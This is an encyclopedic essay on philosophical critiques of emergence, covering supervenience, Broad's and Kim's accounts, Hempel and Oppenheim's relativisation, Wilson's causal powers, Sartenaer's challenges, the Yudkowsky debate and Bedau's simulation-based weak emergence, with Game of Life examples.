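# Critiques of emergence: arbitrary levels and the step from models to nature

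## What a claim of emergence says

In philosophy and the sciences of complex systems, a whole shows emergence when it has a property that its parts lack and that is in some sense new relative to them. The usual examples are flocks of birds, traffic jams, ant colonies and, much more contentiously, consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the dust and debris that compose it, yet a meteorologist can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. A claim of emergence needs both ideas, because it becomes a form of dualism if the whole doesn't depend on its matter, and if the whole has no autonomy, there is only the matter and its arrangement, and calling it "emergent" adds nothing.

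The definition depends mostly on the phrase "in some sense new", which is vague. A sack of potatoes has a total weight that no potato in it has, but hardly anyone would call that weight emergent. George Henry Lewes, who brought the term into philosophy in 1875, excluded such cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, he called an effect "resultant" if one can calculate it by adding and subtracting the contributions of the parts, and "emergent" if it differs in quality from its causes. Most later definitions try to make this difference in quality precise.

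### A gas and its temperature

A litre of helium at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. Listing the position and velocity of every atom would describe the gas at the micro-level, by its parts. An engineer describes the same gas at the macro-level, with a few larger-scale variables such as pressure, volume and temperature. The temperature can be calculated from the micro-level description, because the atoms' average kinetic energy equals (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

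The rule discards almost all the detail about individual atoms. Three atoms with energies 1, 2 and 3 have an average energy of 2, and so do three atoms with energies 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 1 and 5. A rule that assigns many micro-states to one macro-state is called a coarse-graining. Scientists value this one because they can still use the average to make predictions. Halving the volume of the gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, whatever the individual atoms are doing.

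Two samples of helium that match atom for atom cannot differ in temperature. Philosophers say that the temperature supervenes on the atoms, meaning that there can be no difference at the macro-level without some difference at the micro-level. The converse does not hold, since two gases at the same temperature will nearly always differ in their atoms. Jaegwon Kim gave a standard formal definition in 1984, which relates a family A of macro-level properties to a family B of micro-level ones. A strongly supervenes on B if, necessarily, anything that has a property F from A also has some property G from B, and necessarily anything that has G has F. For the gas, F might be "has a temperature of 300 kelvin" and G an exact specification of how all the atoms are moving.

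Supervenience is a weaker condition than it may look. *Emergent Properties*, a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, contains a short proof that it is the same as functional dependence, because each micro-level property goes with exactly one macro-level property, which makes the second a function of the first. So every coarse-graining produces macro-states that supervene, including ones that engineers have no use for. For example, "the number of atoms in the left half of the jar is even" supervenes on the atoms just as the temperature does.

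Reduction also requires that someone derive or explain the macro-level property from the parts, their arrangement and their laws. This is possible for a thin gas. An atom that bounces off a wall pushes it in proportion to the atom's momentum. Faster atoms push harder and hit more often, so their contribution to the pressure grows with the square of their speed, and therefore with their kinetic energy. If we add up the contributions of N atoms flying in all directions and neglect the forces between them, pressure times volume equals two-thirds of the total kinetic energy. Substituting (3/2)kT for the average kinetic energy of an atom gives pV = NkT, the gas law that chemists had already found by measurement.

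### Weak and strong

Claims of emergence differ over whether such a derivation always exists, at least in principle. A property is strongly emergent if it depends on the parts but nobody could deduce it from them, even with unlimited knowledge and computing power. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the micro-level rules but is difficult or surprising to derive. On the philosopher Mark Bedau's definition, one can derive it only by simulating the system. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes the two forms by whether they are compatible with physicalism, the view that physical phenomena constitute and determine everything in nature. Only her weak form is compatible.

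Weak and strong emergentists usually both accept supervenience, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. On some accounts, they can differ over how strongly to read "necessarily" in Kim's definition. A weak emergentist thinks the link between base and property holds unconditionally, so once the atoms are in place, nothing more is needed. A strong emergentist thinks the link holds only given the laws of nature, which include extra laws that apply at the higher level. Without those extra laws, the emergent property would be missing even if every atom stayed where it is.

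The strong version has the longer history. In 1843, John Stuart Mill distinguished causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, like forces acting on a particle, from causes whose joint effect is not such a sum, as when chemicals combine. In 1925, C. D. Broad held that irreducible laws connect each order of nature with the next, and that even a "mathematical archangel" could not work out these laws in advance from the parts. Quantum mechanics and molecular biology then explained much of what Broad's generation had thought inexplicable, and the idea went out of fashion until research on non-linear complex systems revived it in the 1970s. Later writers inherited from the British emergentists what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a layered view of nature, with physics at the bottom and chemistry, biology and psychology stacked above it, and talk of "levels"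 still tends to imply this view.

Current reference works disagree about what kind of claim weak emergence is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as epistemological, because it concerns what people who know the lower level would expect or be able to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents weak emergentists as believing that cells and organisms are as real as anything in a finished physics. A critic of weak emergence therefore has to say which claim they are disputing.

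### A glider in the Game of Life

Much of the argument about weak emergence uses an example that leaves nothing hidden. In October 1970 Gardner, in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, introduced readers of Scientific American to a game by the Cambridge mathematician John Conway. The board is an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours: four along the sides and four at the corners. At every tick all cells change together, by one fixed rule:

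- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies of overcrowding, and one with fewer than two dies of isolation.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Those rules are the complete physics of this world, and each state of the board determines the next. The leftmost frame below shows the starting position, which has five live cells. A # marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one. All five frames show the same sixteen squares, and the rest of the board is dead.

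```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first tick the topmost live cell and the one at the far left have a single live neighbour each, and both die. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours, one at the left of the second row and one below the middle of the third, and both come alive. At the second tick one cell dies of isolation and another, with four live neighbours, dies of overcrowding, while two more come alive. The third and fourth ticks also bring two deaths and two births each, so the count stays at five. After two ticks the shape is the original flipped about a diagonal and moved down one row. After four it is the original shape again, one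 cell down and one to the right. This pattern is called the glider, and on an otherwise empty board it repeats the cycle forever.

The glider is a pattern that moves across the grid, though the cells themselves only switch on and off. None of the five cells that were live at the start stays live through all four ticks. The pattern has a law of its own, which is that it moves one cell diagonally every four ticks. To find where it will be after 400 ticks, one can update the grid 400 times or count 100 cells down and 100 to the right. The shortcut works as long as the glider's path stays clear. If the glider runs into something, one generally has to go back to updating the cells.

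The glider supervenes on the cells, since fixing the cells fixes where the gliders are. The bookkeeping above also reduces its motion completely, in four steps. So the glider is not a candidate for strong emergence. Knowing the rule does not settle whether the glider is a new thing in any weaker sense, or whether "glider" is just a convenient name for some cells.

The same question applies to neural networks on a far larger scale, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the system-wide properties of "connectionist networks", an older name for them, among the stock examples of weak emergence. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. These multipliers make up most of the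 network's parameters, of which a large language model has billions or more. Training sets the parameters automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in the text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of arithmetic questions that the model answers correctly. The parameters belong to the micro-level, and "can do arithmetic" is a description at the macro-level.

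### Real, or just in models?

In November 2002, members of the everything-list, an email discussion group about the idea that all possible universes exist, were arguing over Stephen Wolfram's new book on cellular automata (grid worlds such as the Game of Life). One of the threads that grew out of this was titled "Is emergence real or just in models?", which is a plain statement of the issue.

Colin Hales had already given a version of the second answer in a message of 24 November, which Tim May (2002) quoted at length in a reply headed "Re: Algorithmic Revolution?". Hales took emergence to be a "repositioning of the observer", after which the mathematics used so far stops being relevant. On his view, an observer's scope defines the mathematics, so the description includes the prejudices of the observer's position. Applied to the glider, this would mean that someone who updates cells and someone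 who tracks gliders observe the same board from different positions, and "emergence" is a name for the move between those positions.

Russell Standish had come close to this on another mailing list two years earlier. Standish (2000) argued that we can know only models of the real world, so emergence in a model of the world and emergence in an abstract model seem to be the same thing. In *On Complexity and Emergence* (2001), he treats both complexity and emergence as inherently context-dependent, and suggests that scientists have failed to agree on these terms partly because this dependence seems subjective.

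Eric Hawthorne took the other side on 27 November, arguing that emergent systems are real. He expected that objective criteria would one day settle whether such a system had existed at a given time and place. He grants Hales that to see a higher-level system, somebody has to pick a granularity and decide which aspects of the phenomenon to leave out, and that this is work on a model. But whether the real system then behaves as the simple model predicts does not depend on the modeller. If it does behave that way, Hawthorne concludes, the system has some properties that correspond to those of the model, and it has them whether or not anyone builds the model. He also requires that the regularity arose from parts that came together in a certain configuration, and that it is generic enough that other parts could in theory have produced it.

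The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Hales is discussing where a macro-level description comes from, while Hawthorne is discussing whether it fits once somebody has it. May, answering Hawthorne the next day, offered an example that partly supports both. The rules of Go fit on a small index card and do not mention "thickness" or "influence", yet anyone who has played knows that stones on the board have both. May admitted that human notions partly shape the concept of influence, but still thought that a proper account of Go has to include it. Hawthorne's argument leaves open how much a good fit proves, because many descriptions fit a system to some degree and he gives no rule for deciding which of them pick out something real.

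Critics of emergence have raised four objections. Kim complained that philosophers define emergence mostly by what it is not (not deducible, not predictable, not reducible) rather than by what it is. A second objection is that the observer chooses which parts make up a whole and which variables make up a level, so the emergence may depend on that choice. A third concerns drawing conclusions about nature from a model. May rejected one such inference when he wrote that the depth of patterns in cellular automata does not make gold watches and bacteria evidence that the universe is a cellular automaton. The fourth is that people designed many of the showcase examples, such as the glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders without end, and a designed example may be a poor guide to what arises without a designer.

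## Definitions that say only what emergence is not

When philosophers explain what makes a property emergent, they usually list things that nobody can do with it. Nobody can deduce it from the parts, predict it from them, explain it by them or reduce it to them. (Researchers who study language models have a definition of much the same shape, since an ability counts as "emergent" for them partly because extrapolation from smaller models did not predict it.) Kim (2006), in *Emergence: Core ideas and issues*, objected to definitions of this kind. His complaint has three premises:

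1. To call a property emergent is to say that it is irreducible to the parts, or that nobody could predict or explain it from them.
2. Each of those terms reports that some relation between whole and parts does not hold.
3. Knowing that one relation does not hold does not tell anyone which relation does.

Such a definition therefore leaves open what connects the whole with its parts, which is presumably what people wanted to know when they asked what emergence was.

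Kim defends the last premise by comparing it with colours. Red things share something, but if we know only that a thing isn't red, we know almost nothing about it, because grass, numbers, atoms and thoughts are all not red. He thinks relations work the same way. Successful reductions have something in common. But number theory does not reduce to hydrodynamics, nor geology to economics, and Kim sees nothing that those failures share with the failure of an emergent property to reduce to its base.

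Kim's complaint does not hold for definitions in general. An irrational number is defined as one that is not a ratio of two whole numbers, yet mathematicians have proved a lot about irrational numbers, such as that their decimal expansions never settle into a repeating block. The negative definition works because mathematicians already have a positive account of the real numbers, and "irrational" picks out a definite subset of them. So Kim's complaint depends on whether emergentists have a similar positive account of how wholes relate to parts. The obvious candidate is supervenience. Kim thinks it is inadequate, and his reasons are easier to follow once we know what the negative half of the definition originally meant.

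### What Broad denied

Most later definitions derive from C. D. Broad's in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), which Kim quotes at length. Broad asks whether someone with the most complete knowledge of how certain components behave, both separately and in other combinations, could deduce the characteristic behaviour of a new whole made from them. The deduction is possible, at least in theory, on what Broad calls the mechanistic theory, but impossible even in theory on the theory of emergence.

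In both theories, the components and their arrangement determine the behaviour. Broad's example was silver chloride. He thought its characteristic properties were emergent, but he granted that any whole made of silver and chlorine in the right proportions and relations would have them. He denied only that a chemist could work them out by studying silver, chlorine and their other compounds, without examining silver chloride.

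An emergent property is easy to predict once somebody has examined it. Kim's stock example is pain and "C-fibres", a philosophers' placeholder for whatever nerve activity goes with pain. If Jones's C-fibres will fire at noon, and everyone whose C-fibres fire feels pain, then Jones will feel pain at noon. But people can learn the general law linking C-fibres to pain only by observing pains. It is one of what Broad called trans-ordinal laws, which connect two orders of nature. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, calls this inductive prediction and contrasts it with theoretical prediction, which may draw only on facts and laws about the parts. Emergentists deny only that emergent properties can be predicted theoretically. Kim adds that a property is still theoretically predictable even if deriving it takes an enormous calculation. By that standard, neither the pressure of helium nor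 the motion of a glider is emergent.

Broad's definition is negative but not empty. Anyone who applies it to silver chloride makes a claim about what chemists and physicists will never deduce, and that claim can turn out to be false. Kim thinks such claims did turn out to be false for various chemical and biological properties, but that emergentists were probably right about the felt qualities of experience. Critics often fail to distinguish the objection that a definition of emergence leaves the link between whole and parts unstated from the objection that it rules nothing out, and only the first applies to Broad's definition.

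### A theory and a date

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that the statement that nobody can deduce a property from the parts is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as a part, which attributes of the parts the description may mention, and which theory provides the laws for the deduction. They defined a characteristic of an object as emergent, relative to a theory, a part-whole relation and a list of attributes, if one cannot use that theory to deduce the characteristic from a description of the parts in terms of those attributes.

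Changing any of these can change the answer. The transparency of water, for example, is emergent if the parts are hydrogen and oxygen atoms and the theory is the chemistry of 1850. If we keep the atoms but use quantum mechanics, physicists can calculate, at least roughly, which wavelengths of light water absorbs, and there is little reason left to call its transparency emergent. The list of attributes matters just as much. If the attributes of hydrogen include forming a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen, the transparency of water follows immediately, whatever the theory. Any property could be made non-emergent in the same way, so somebody has to decide which attributes to leave off the list.

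Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that whether a phenomenon is emergent depends on what is known at the time, not on a trait the phenomenon has in itself. A characteristic that is emergent relative to today's theories may not be emergent relative to later ones. On their reading, "living things have emergent properties" means only that present-day physics and chemistry cannot explain certain biological phenomena from the atoms and molecules in an organism. That may well be true, but biologists already knew it. Kim reports that Hempel and Ernest Nagel, among the most influential philosophers of science of the period, thought the classic idea of emergence was confused, and that the part they were willing to keep usually turned out to be trivial. He blames this positivist outlook for keeping emergence out of mainstream philosophy of science from the 1930s to the 1960s.

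Broad can answer the point about dates, because he wrote of the most complete knowledge of the components. He can therefore define emergence relative to the final, true theory of the parts, whatever it turns out to be. Emergence then no longer depends on the date, though it still depends on the choice of parts and attributes. But nobody has the final theory, so failed attempts to derive a property show at most that nobody has derived it yet. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore showed that the usual evidence for emergent properties in Broad's sense, the lack of a derivation, is evidence about current theories, but they did not prove that there are no such properties.

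Kim tried to give "irreducible" a meaning that depends less on the state of science. He models reduction on the case of the gene. Biologists first describe a gene by its job, as whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring. Then they find the thing that does the job, which is DNA, and explain how DNA does it. Kim calls this functional reduction. Pain would go the same way if "pain" just meant a state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes aversive behaviour. Suppose neuroscientists found a neural state N that fits the description. Kim's derivation would then go like this:

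- This animal is in state N.
- In animals like this one, tissue damage causes N, and N causes aversive behaviour.
- To be in pain is, by definition, to be in some state with those causes and effects.
- So this animal is in pain.

None of this argument's premises is a trans-ordinal law. The premise about what pain is only gives the meaning of a word and adds no fact about when pains occur. Kim calls a property emergent if it can't be reduced in this way, which for him depends on whether anyone can define it by its causes and effects. He agrees with those who think that nobody can define the way pain feels like this.

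Defining emergent properties as those that are not functionally reducible moves much of the question from physics to concepts, but the answer still depends partly on what is known at the time. Kim concedes that people often use empirical knowledge to decide which causes and effects belong in a definition, and that the boundary between conceptual and empirical matters is vague and shifts. "Not functionally reducible" is also still a negative description that only specifies more exactly what has failed.

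### Why supervenience does not help

Kim thinks that emergentists have to accept supervenience. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick described a "radical" kind of emergence in which the parts, their arrangement and their laws do not necessitate the emergent property. Two systems could then be identical molecule for molecule, even though only one was a live mouse. Kim asks what "emerges from" could mean in such a case. If pains were scattered at random over neural states, no one would have reason to say that a pain emerged from one neural state rather than another.

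Kim argues that supervenience doesn't supply the positive half of the definition, even though it seems to describe how an emergent property depends on its base. Supervenience means only that two sets of properties vary together, and doesn't explain why. He compares this with ethics, where philosophers with very different theories agree that two acts alike in every factual respect cannot differ in whether they are right, but disagree about why. An ethical naturalist explains the principle by defining moral terms in factual ones, such as what gives pleasure. An intuitionist posits necessary connections that we detect by a moral sense. An anti-realist thinks the principle is just a rule of consistency for moral talk.

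Saying that the mental supervenes on the physical does not distinguish emergentism from other views of the mind. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, can accept it, and so can epiphenomenalists, who hold that mental states have no effects. The proof that supervenience amounts to functional dependence supports this conclusion, since even "the number of atoms in the left half of the jar is even" meets that condition.

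Supervenience is informative only if someone names the relation underneath it, which an emergentist of Broad's type cannot do. If anybody explained why C-fibre activity goes with pain and not with an itch, pain would no longer be emergent. Samuel Alexander, another of the British emergentists, advised people to accept such connections with "natural piety". Kim stresses that on this view there is no further fact to know, so the difficulty does not come from human ignorance. The dependence is then only a covariation that nobody can explain even in principle, so adding supervenience to irreducibility adds one essentially negative condition to another.

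This argument seems to prove a bit less than Kim suggests. Physicists also treat their most basic laws as unexplained, yet such laws can have a great deal of positive content. Coulomb's law, for example, gives the size of the electric force between any two charges at any distance. If emergentists had comparable laws that let them predict what experience would go with a brain state nobody had examined before, they would have a good answer for experience. They would still have to say what those laws had in common with the laws for silver chloride, besides the fact that nobody could derive either. Kim's demand is hardest to meet for those who want emergence to be one general relation found in chemistry, biology and psychology alike.

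He thinks a positive characterisation has to explain why emergent properties supervene on their bases yet do not reduce to them, and has to make sense of their causal powers. He lists several recent attempts, including Bedau's definition in terms of simulation, and leaves open whether any of them will succeed. In a footnote he admits that his own argument makes the prospects for the classical version look dubious.

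### Does the word exclude anything?

Hillis (1988), writing outside academic philosophy, made the complaint more bluntly in an essay on intelligence as an emergent behaviour. He thought the idea of emergence was popular in large part because it was inscrutable. In his view, it let people believe in physical causes while denying that thought could be explained reductively. For those who feared a mechanical account of the mind, he wrote, ignorance of how local interactions produced the overall behaviour was "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

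Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, made a similar charge in his 2007 post *The Futility of Emergence*. *Emergence Spirals*, a critical reply, summarizes it as the claim that people use the word vaguely, as a mysterious explanation in place of a real one. Yudkowsky objects to "emergence" as an explanation in its own right, but he accepts "emerges from", like "is caused by", when a specific model follows. He asks what the word excludes and what it predicts. If every phenomenon that arises from the interaction of many simpler elements is emergent, then so is everything larger than a quark. He also thinks that learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't let anyone predict anything new about real minds.

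Yudkowsky also proposed testing the word "emergent" by deleting it from the sentence "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing", or replacing it with "magical", and asking whether the new sentence fits a different set of possible observations. He thinks that all three versions fit the same set.

Deleting the word "emergent" is a good test, but the result depends on what the speaker meant by it. In Broad's sense, the deletion removes the very strong claim that nobody could deduce intelligence even from complete knowledge of neurons. In Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, it removes a report that current neuroscience can't do this, which most readers already knew. If "emergent" applies to any property that a whole has and its parts lack, it removes the claim that single neurons are not intelligent. The deletion removes nothing only when the speaker had no definition in mind, and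 Yudkowsky was complaining about such speakers.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (DragonGod, 2017) defines an emergent property as one that the parts lack, and argues that calling something emergent makes a testable claim. Someone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain predicts that no single neuron is conscious to any degree, and one slightly conscious neuron would refute this. DragonGod also denies that every property above the level of quarks is emergent, because elementary particles already have mass and charge. The post compares "emergent" with "recursive". Quicksort sorts a list by dividing it into smaller lists and sorting each in the same way. A programmer who learns only that quicksort is recursive can't yet write it, but knows what kind of algorithm to look for, and would lose that information if the word were removed or replaced with "magical".

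One commenter objects that DragonGod's definition is still far too broad. Under it, having some mass is not emergent, but having a mass of more than a kilogram is, because a brain has that property and no neuron does. Nobody who calls consciousness emergent means that it is like weighing more than a kilogram. To exclude such cases, people add that the emergent property must be of a "different kind" from the properties of the parts, but that phrase is about as vague as "emergence" itself.

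Another commenter suggests counting a property as emergent only if it makes no sense to ask about it in the parts. Every part has some mass, so mass does not count as emergent. The objector replies that one can also ask how conscious a neuron is and answer "not at all", in which case consciousness does not count as emergent either. The objector seems right that the result depends on how widely one chooses to ask the question.

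An exchange under the original post, reprinted in *Is Emergence Magic?* (a discussion of *Emergence Spirals*), bears more directly on exclusion. A commenter offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. (A superconductor carries an electric current with no resistance.) Yudkowsky agreed, but said that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another commenter, Perplexed, disagreed, arguing that a piece of metal that does not superconduct consists of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared in the whole.

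*Perplexed* is right if emergence is defined by what the parts lack. Lead superconducts below about 7 kelvin although no single lead atom does, so its superconductivity is emergent. Warm lead doesn't superconduct and neither do its atoms, so the absence of superconductivity is not emergent. The word therefore excludes something, because it can apply to a property without applying to its absence.

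An anonymous participant thought that Yudkowsky had meant ordinary conductivity, which is also a collective behaviour and so also emergent. A later commenter points out that this would not be a contradiction, since two different phenomena can both be emergent. But if ordinary conduction in copper and superconduction in lead are both emergent, calling them emergent does not explain why lead loses its resistance in the cold and copper, as far as anyone has found, does not. To explain the difference, physicists need an account of how the electrons in each metal interact.

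Other defenders use "emergent" to rule out central control or conscious design. In this sense, calling an ant colony's search for food emergent means that no ant directs it. That claim is informative, and finding an ant that directed the search would refute it. Applied to intelligence, the word means that no neuron is in charge of the rest and that nobody had to design the system.

But this is a different concept from Perplexed's. A watch's timekeeping is emergent if emergence means that the parts lack the property, since no cog can tell the time, but not if it means that there was no designer. A commenter under DragonGod's post quotes Yudkowsky's 2009 remark that people keep telling him emergence has a useful meaning, and that the meaning is different every time. A participant in *Is Emergence Magic?* adds that giving an idea's name to a different idea doesn't answer a criticism of the original.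 That seems fair, though the new idea may be a good one.

The same discussion contains a more modest defence, that the word classifies explanations without supplying one. Suppose a driver asks why the traffic has stopped. A lorry may have overturned a mile ahead, or the road may be so full that whenever one driver brakes, the next has to brake harder, and the slowdown grows as it travels backwards. Someone who calls the jam emergent tells the driver to expect the second kind of answer but has not yet given it. A participant notes that "reductionistic" is no better as an explanation if one stops there. Yudkowsky could accept all this, because he objects to people who do stop there.

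It is unclear how many people that is. One participant searched for the phrase "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, describes emergence as "something magical". Others replied that Johnson was speaking loosely, that he went straight on to ants following simple rules, and that a search can turn up a bad statement of almost any idea. They also thought Yudkowsky should have argued with the leading proponents of emergence. These are reasonable points, and a handful of search results can't show how people generally use a word.

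Some speakers also switch between a safe claim and a bold one. *The reality of emergence*, a page on the same forum as Yudkowsky's post, uses the statement that consciousness is an emergent property of neurons as an example. The safe reading is that at least one of all possible systems of 10¹¹ neurons is conscious. The bold reading is that most of them are, because complexity is enough, so a simulation of sufficiently many randomly connected neurons is bound to become conscious. The bold claim makes a prediction, but whenever a simulation fails to become conscious, its defenders can say that it had too few neurons or ran too slowly. In practice, the claim therefore excludes as little as Yudkowsky feared.

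### New powers

Wilson largely agrees with Kim about what is missing. She thinks it isn't enough to stipulate, or to accept as a brute fact, that some things both depend on their parts and are autonomous from them. She wants an intelligible account of how this can be so. Her account uses causal powers in a deliberately thin sense. A feature's powers are its contributions to what its bearer can bring about. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls to the floor because it has mass, so the first power belongs to its magnetism and the second to its mass.

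In Wilson's definition, a feature S of a whole is strongly emergent from a base feature P if S depends on P at the same time and has at least one power that P lacks. The base feature belongs to the whole configuration of parts and all their relations, not to any single part. The mass of a brain is therefore not strongly emergent, because the configuration of neurons already has every power that comes from adding up their masses.

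Strong emergence in this sense is a positive claim, that S can bring about something P could not bring about by itself. The British emergentists' version was concrete enough that physicists could at least look for the forces it described. According to Brian McLaughlin's survey, which Wilson cites, they believed in powers to generate fundamental forces that no pair of elementary particles generates.

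Kim's best-known argument, the exclusion argument, is that an emergent property has no room for powers of its own. Suppose that one emergent property M causes another, M*, as thirst might cause a wish for water. Each has a physical base, P and P*:

```
M  - - ? - ->  M*
|              |
P  --------->  P*
```

Kim begins with M*, which is present whenever its physical base P* is present, whatever happened earlier. So M can cause M* only by causing P*, which means acting downwards on the physical level. But M has a base too, P. P is sufficient for M under the laws of nature, and M is by hypothesis sufficient for P*, so P is sufficient for P*. P can then cause P* without M, and M looks unnecessary. M cannot be a link in a causal chain from P to P* either, because a base does not cause what emerges from it. If P and M both cause P*, then every such effect has two sufficient causes, like a window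 that two stones hit at once, and M contributes nothing that P has not already contributed.

Wilson presents the problem as six assumptions that cannot all be true: higher-level features depend on physical ones, both are real, the higher-level features have effects, they are distinct from their physical bases, every physical effect has a purely physical cause, and effects do not regularly have two sufficient causes at once. Kim rejects the assumption that they are distinct and identifies the higher-level feature with its base.

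A strong emergentist rejects causal closure, the assumption that every physical effect has a purely physical cause. She can then agree with Kim that P is sufficient for P* under the laws, but add that it is sufficient only because it gives rise to M, and M causes P*. The exclusion argument therefore leaves new powers possible, but only if physics gives wrong or incomplete answers inside some complex systems, which experiments would have to test. In the Game of Life the rule for cells is the complete physics, so no glider has a power that its cells lack.

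Wilson's weak emergence keeps closure. The higher-level feature has only some of the powers of its base, and no new ones. A gas's temperature of 300 kelvin can trip a thermostat. The exact motions of its atoms can trip it too, and can also have effects that depend on the details, such as knocking a particular speck of dust to the left. The temperature's powers are then a proper subset of the motions' powers. An effect of the temperature is also an effect of the motions, but the temperature and the motions do not compete to cause it the way the two stones do, because the same power is at work in both.

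This gives a relation between the levels, not just the failure of one. It also shows quite precisely where Wilson disagrees with Kim. Kim holds that when a physical state realises a functional property, that instance of the property has the same causal powers as the state, and he concludes that the two are identical. Wilson thinks the instance has only some of those powers and is therefore distinct from the state.

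Weak emergence is more vulnerable to the charge of triviality. Suppose a device counts the atoms in the left half of the jar and lights a lamp when the number is even. The evenness of the number can light the lamp, and so can the exact state of the atoms, which has many other powers. If weak emergence requires only a proper subset of powers, then having an even number of atoms in the left half of the jar is as emergent as the temperature. Wilson could accept this, but the class of emergent properties would then be enormous, and scientists could not use the label to decide whether a property was worth studying.

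### Sartenaer's three challenges

Sartenaer's *Sixteen Years Later*, whose title refers to Kim's 1999 paper, treats these complaints as challenges that any definition should meet. The positivity challenge is Kim's demand to say what emergence is. The consistency challenge is to explain how something can depend on its base and yet be autonomous from it. The triviality challenge is to avoid definitions under which everything emerges, such as one that counts the one-tonne mass of a wall made from a thousand one-kilogram bricks as emergent.

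His solution starts from consistency. Emergentists have always held that an emergent thing is continuous with its base and also discontinuous with it, and this is a contradiction unless they mean different respects. So he asks in which respect each holds, and gets three kinds of emergence:

- In theoretical emergence, one cannot logically derive theories about the whole from theories about the parts.
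- In explanatory emergence, even full knowledge of the parts' behaviour does not adequately explain the behaviour of the whole.
- In causal emergence, the whole can bring about things that its parts could not bring about by combining their own powers.

He groups theoretical and explanatory emergence together as representational. In both, physical properties realise all the others, and the break lies in our theories or explanations. In causal emergence, everything still consists of physical particles, but some properties have no physical realiser.

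Sartenaer admits that these first descriptions are negative too. To replace them, he looks for two positive relations: the base must determine the emergent property, and the emergent property must determine something in the base. Ideally, the base would realise the property and the property would causally affect the base. Sartenaer calls this the emergentist's "Grail" and argues that it is inconsistent, because a property inherits its causal powers from whatever realises it and so cannot have new ones. An emergentist therefore has to weaken one of the two relations. For causal emergence, Sartenaer keeps downward causation and lets the property supervene on the base without the base realising it. For representational emergence, he keeps realisation and weakens the downward relation.

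Causal emergence meets the consistency challenge, since the continuity concerns what things are made of and the discontinuity concerns what they can do. It also meets the triviality challenge, because a brick wall has no powers beyond those of its bricks in their arrangement. The positivity challenge is harder to meet. The downward half of the definition is as positive as Wilson's new powers and faces the same difficulty with physics. The upward half is supervenience again, with nothing grounding it. Sartenaer argues that this need not be an admission of ignorance, because an emergentist can assert as a fact about the world that nothing grounds the connection. But Kim had already granted that it would be a fact about the world and still did not count it as an account of what connects the levels, so Sartenaer has not advanced the argument on that half of the definition.

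Representational emergence is compatible with physicalism and avoids the exclusion argument because it involves no new causal powers. But it places the discontinuity between our descriptions of the whole and our descriptions of the parts, which again raises Hempel and Oppenheim's question of which theory is meant, and at what date. To avoid relying on the theories we happen to have, an emergentist would need to show that no theory of the parts could ever yield the derivation or the explanation, and failed attempts do not show that.

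## Emergence defined by the need to simulate

Broad thought that nobody could deduce an emergent property from the parts, however much they knew. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) drops that condition. He grants that the parts and their rule determine the result, and asks how anyone could derive it. Suppose a system S consists of many parts whose states change according to a rule D, which he calls the microdynamic. A macrostate P of S is weakly emergent if and only if P "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation".

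A macrostate here is any property that consists wholly in the states of the parts, such as the number of live cells on a Life board. If the system is closed and D is deterministic, the only external condition is the starting state. In other systems, the external conditions also include whatever enters or leaves and the outcome of every chance event. Simulating the system means applying D to the starting state, then to each successive result, to see whether P appears.

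This partly meets Kim's demand for a positive account. D connects the whole with its parts by producing the macrostate one step at a time. The word "only" remains negative, since it means that no shorter derivation exists.

### A glider and a random pattern

Counting 100 cells down and 100 to the right gives a lone glider's position after 400 ticks, without updating the grid 400 times. This works because the rule is the same everywhere and at every tick, so the glider must repeat the movement of its first four ticks from each new position. The calculation is hardly any longer for 4 million ticks. The position of a lone glider is therefore not weakly emergent, even though gliders are a common example in this literature. Bedau agrees that a few ticks are enough to derive the behaviour of such simple patterns arbitrarily far ahead.

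If someone scatters live cells at random over part of the board, it is much harder to find out whether their number will grow for ever. Some patterns do grow for ever, such as a glider gun, which adds five cells with every glider it emits. Others only look as if they might. Bedau's main example, the R pentomino, starts with just five cells:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The R pentomino throws out debris and gliders irregularly for 1103 ticks and then settles down. Apart from the escaped gliders, the remaining patterns are still or blinking and fit in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as Bedau knows, nobody could have found this out without running the pattern, so he counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

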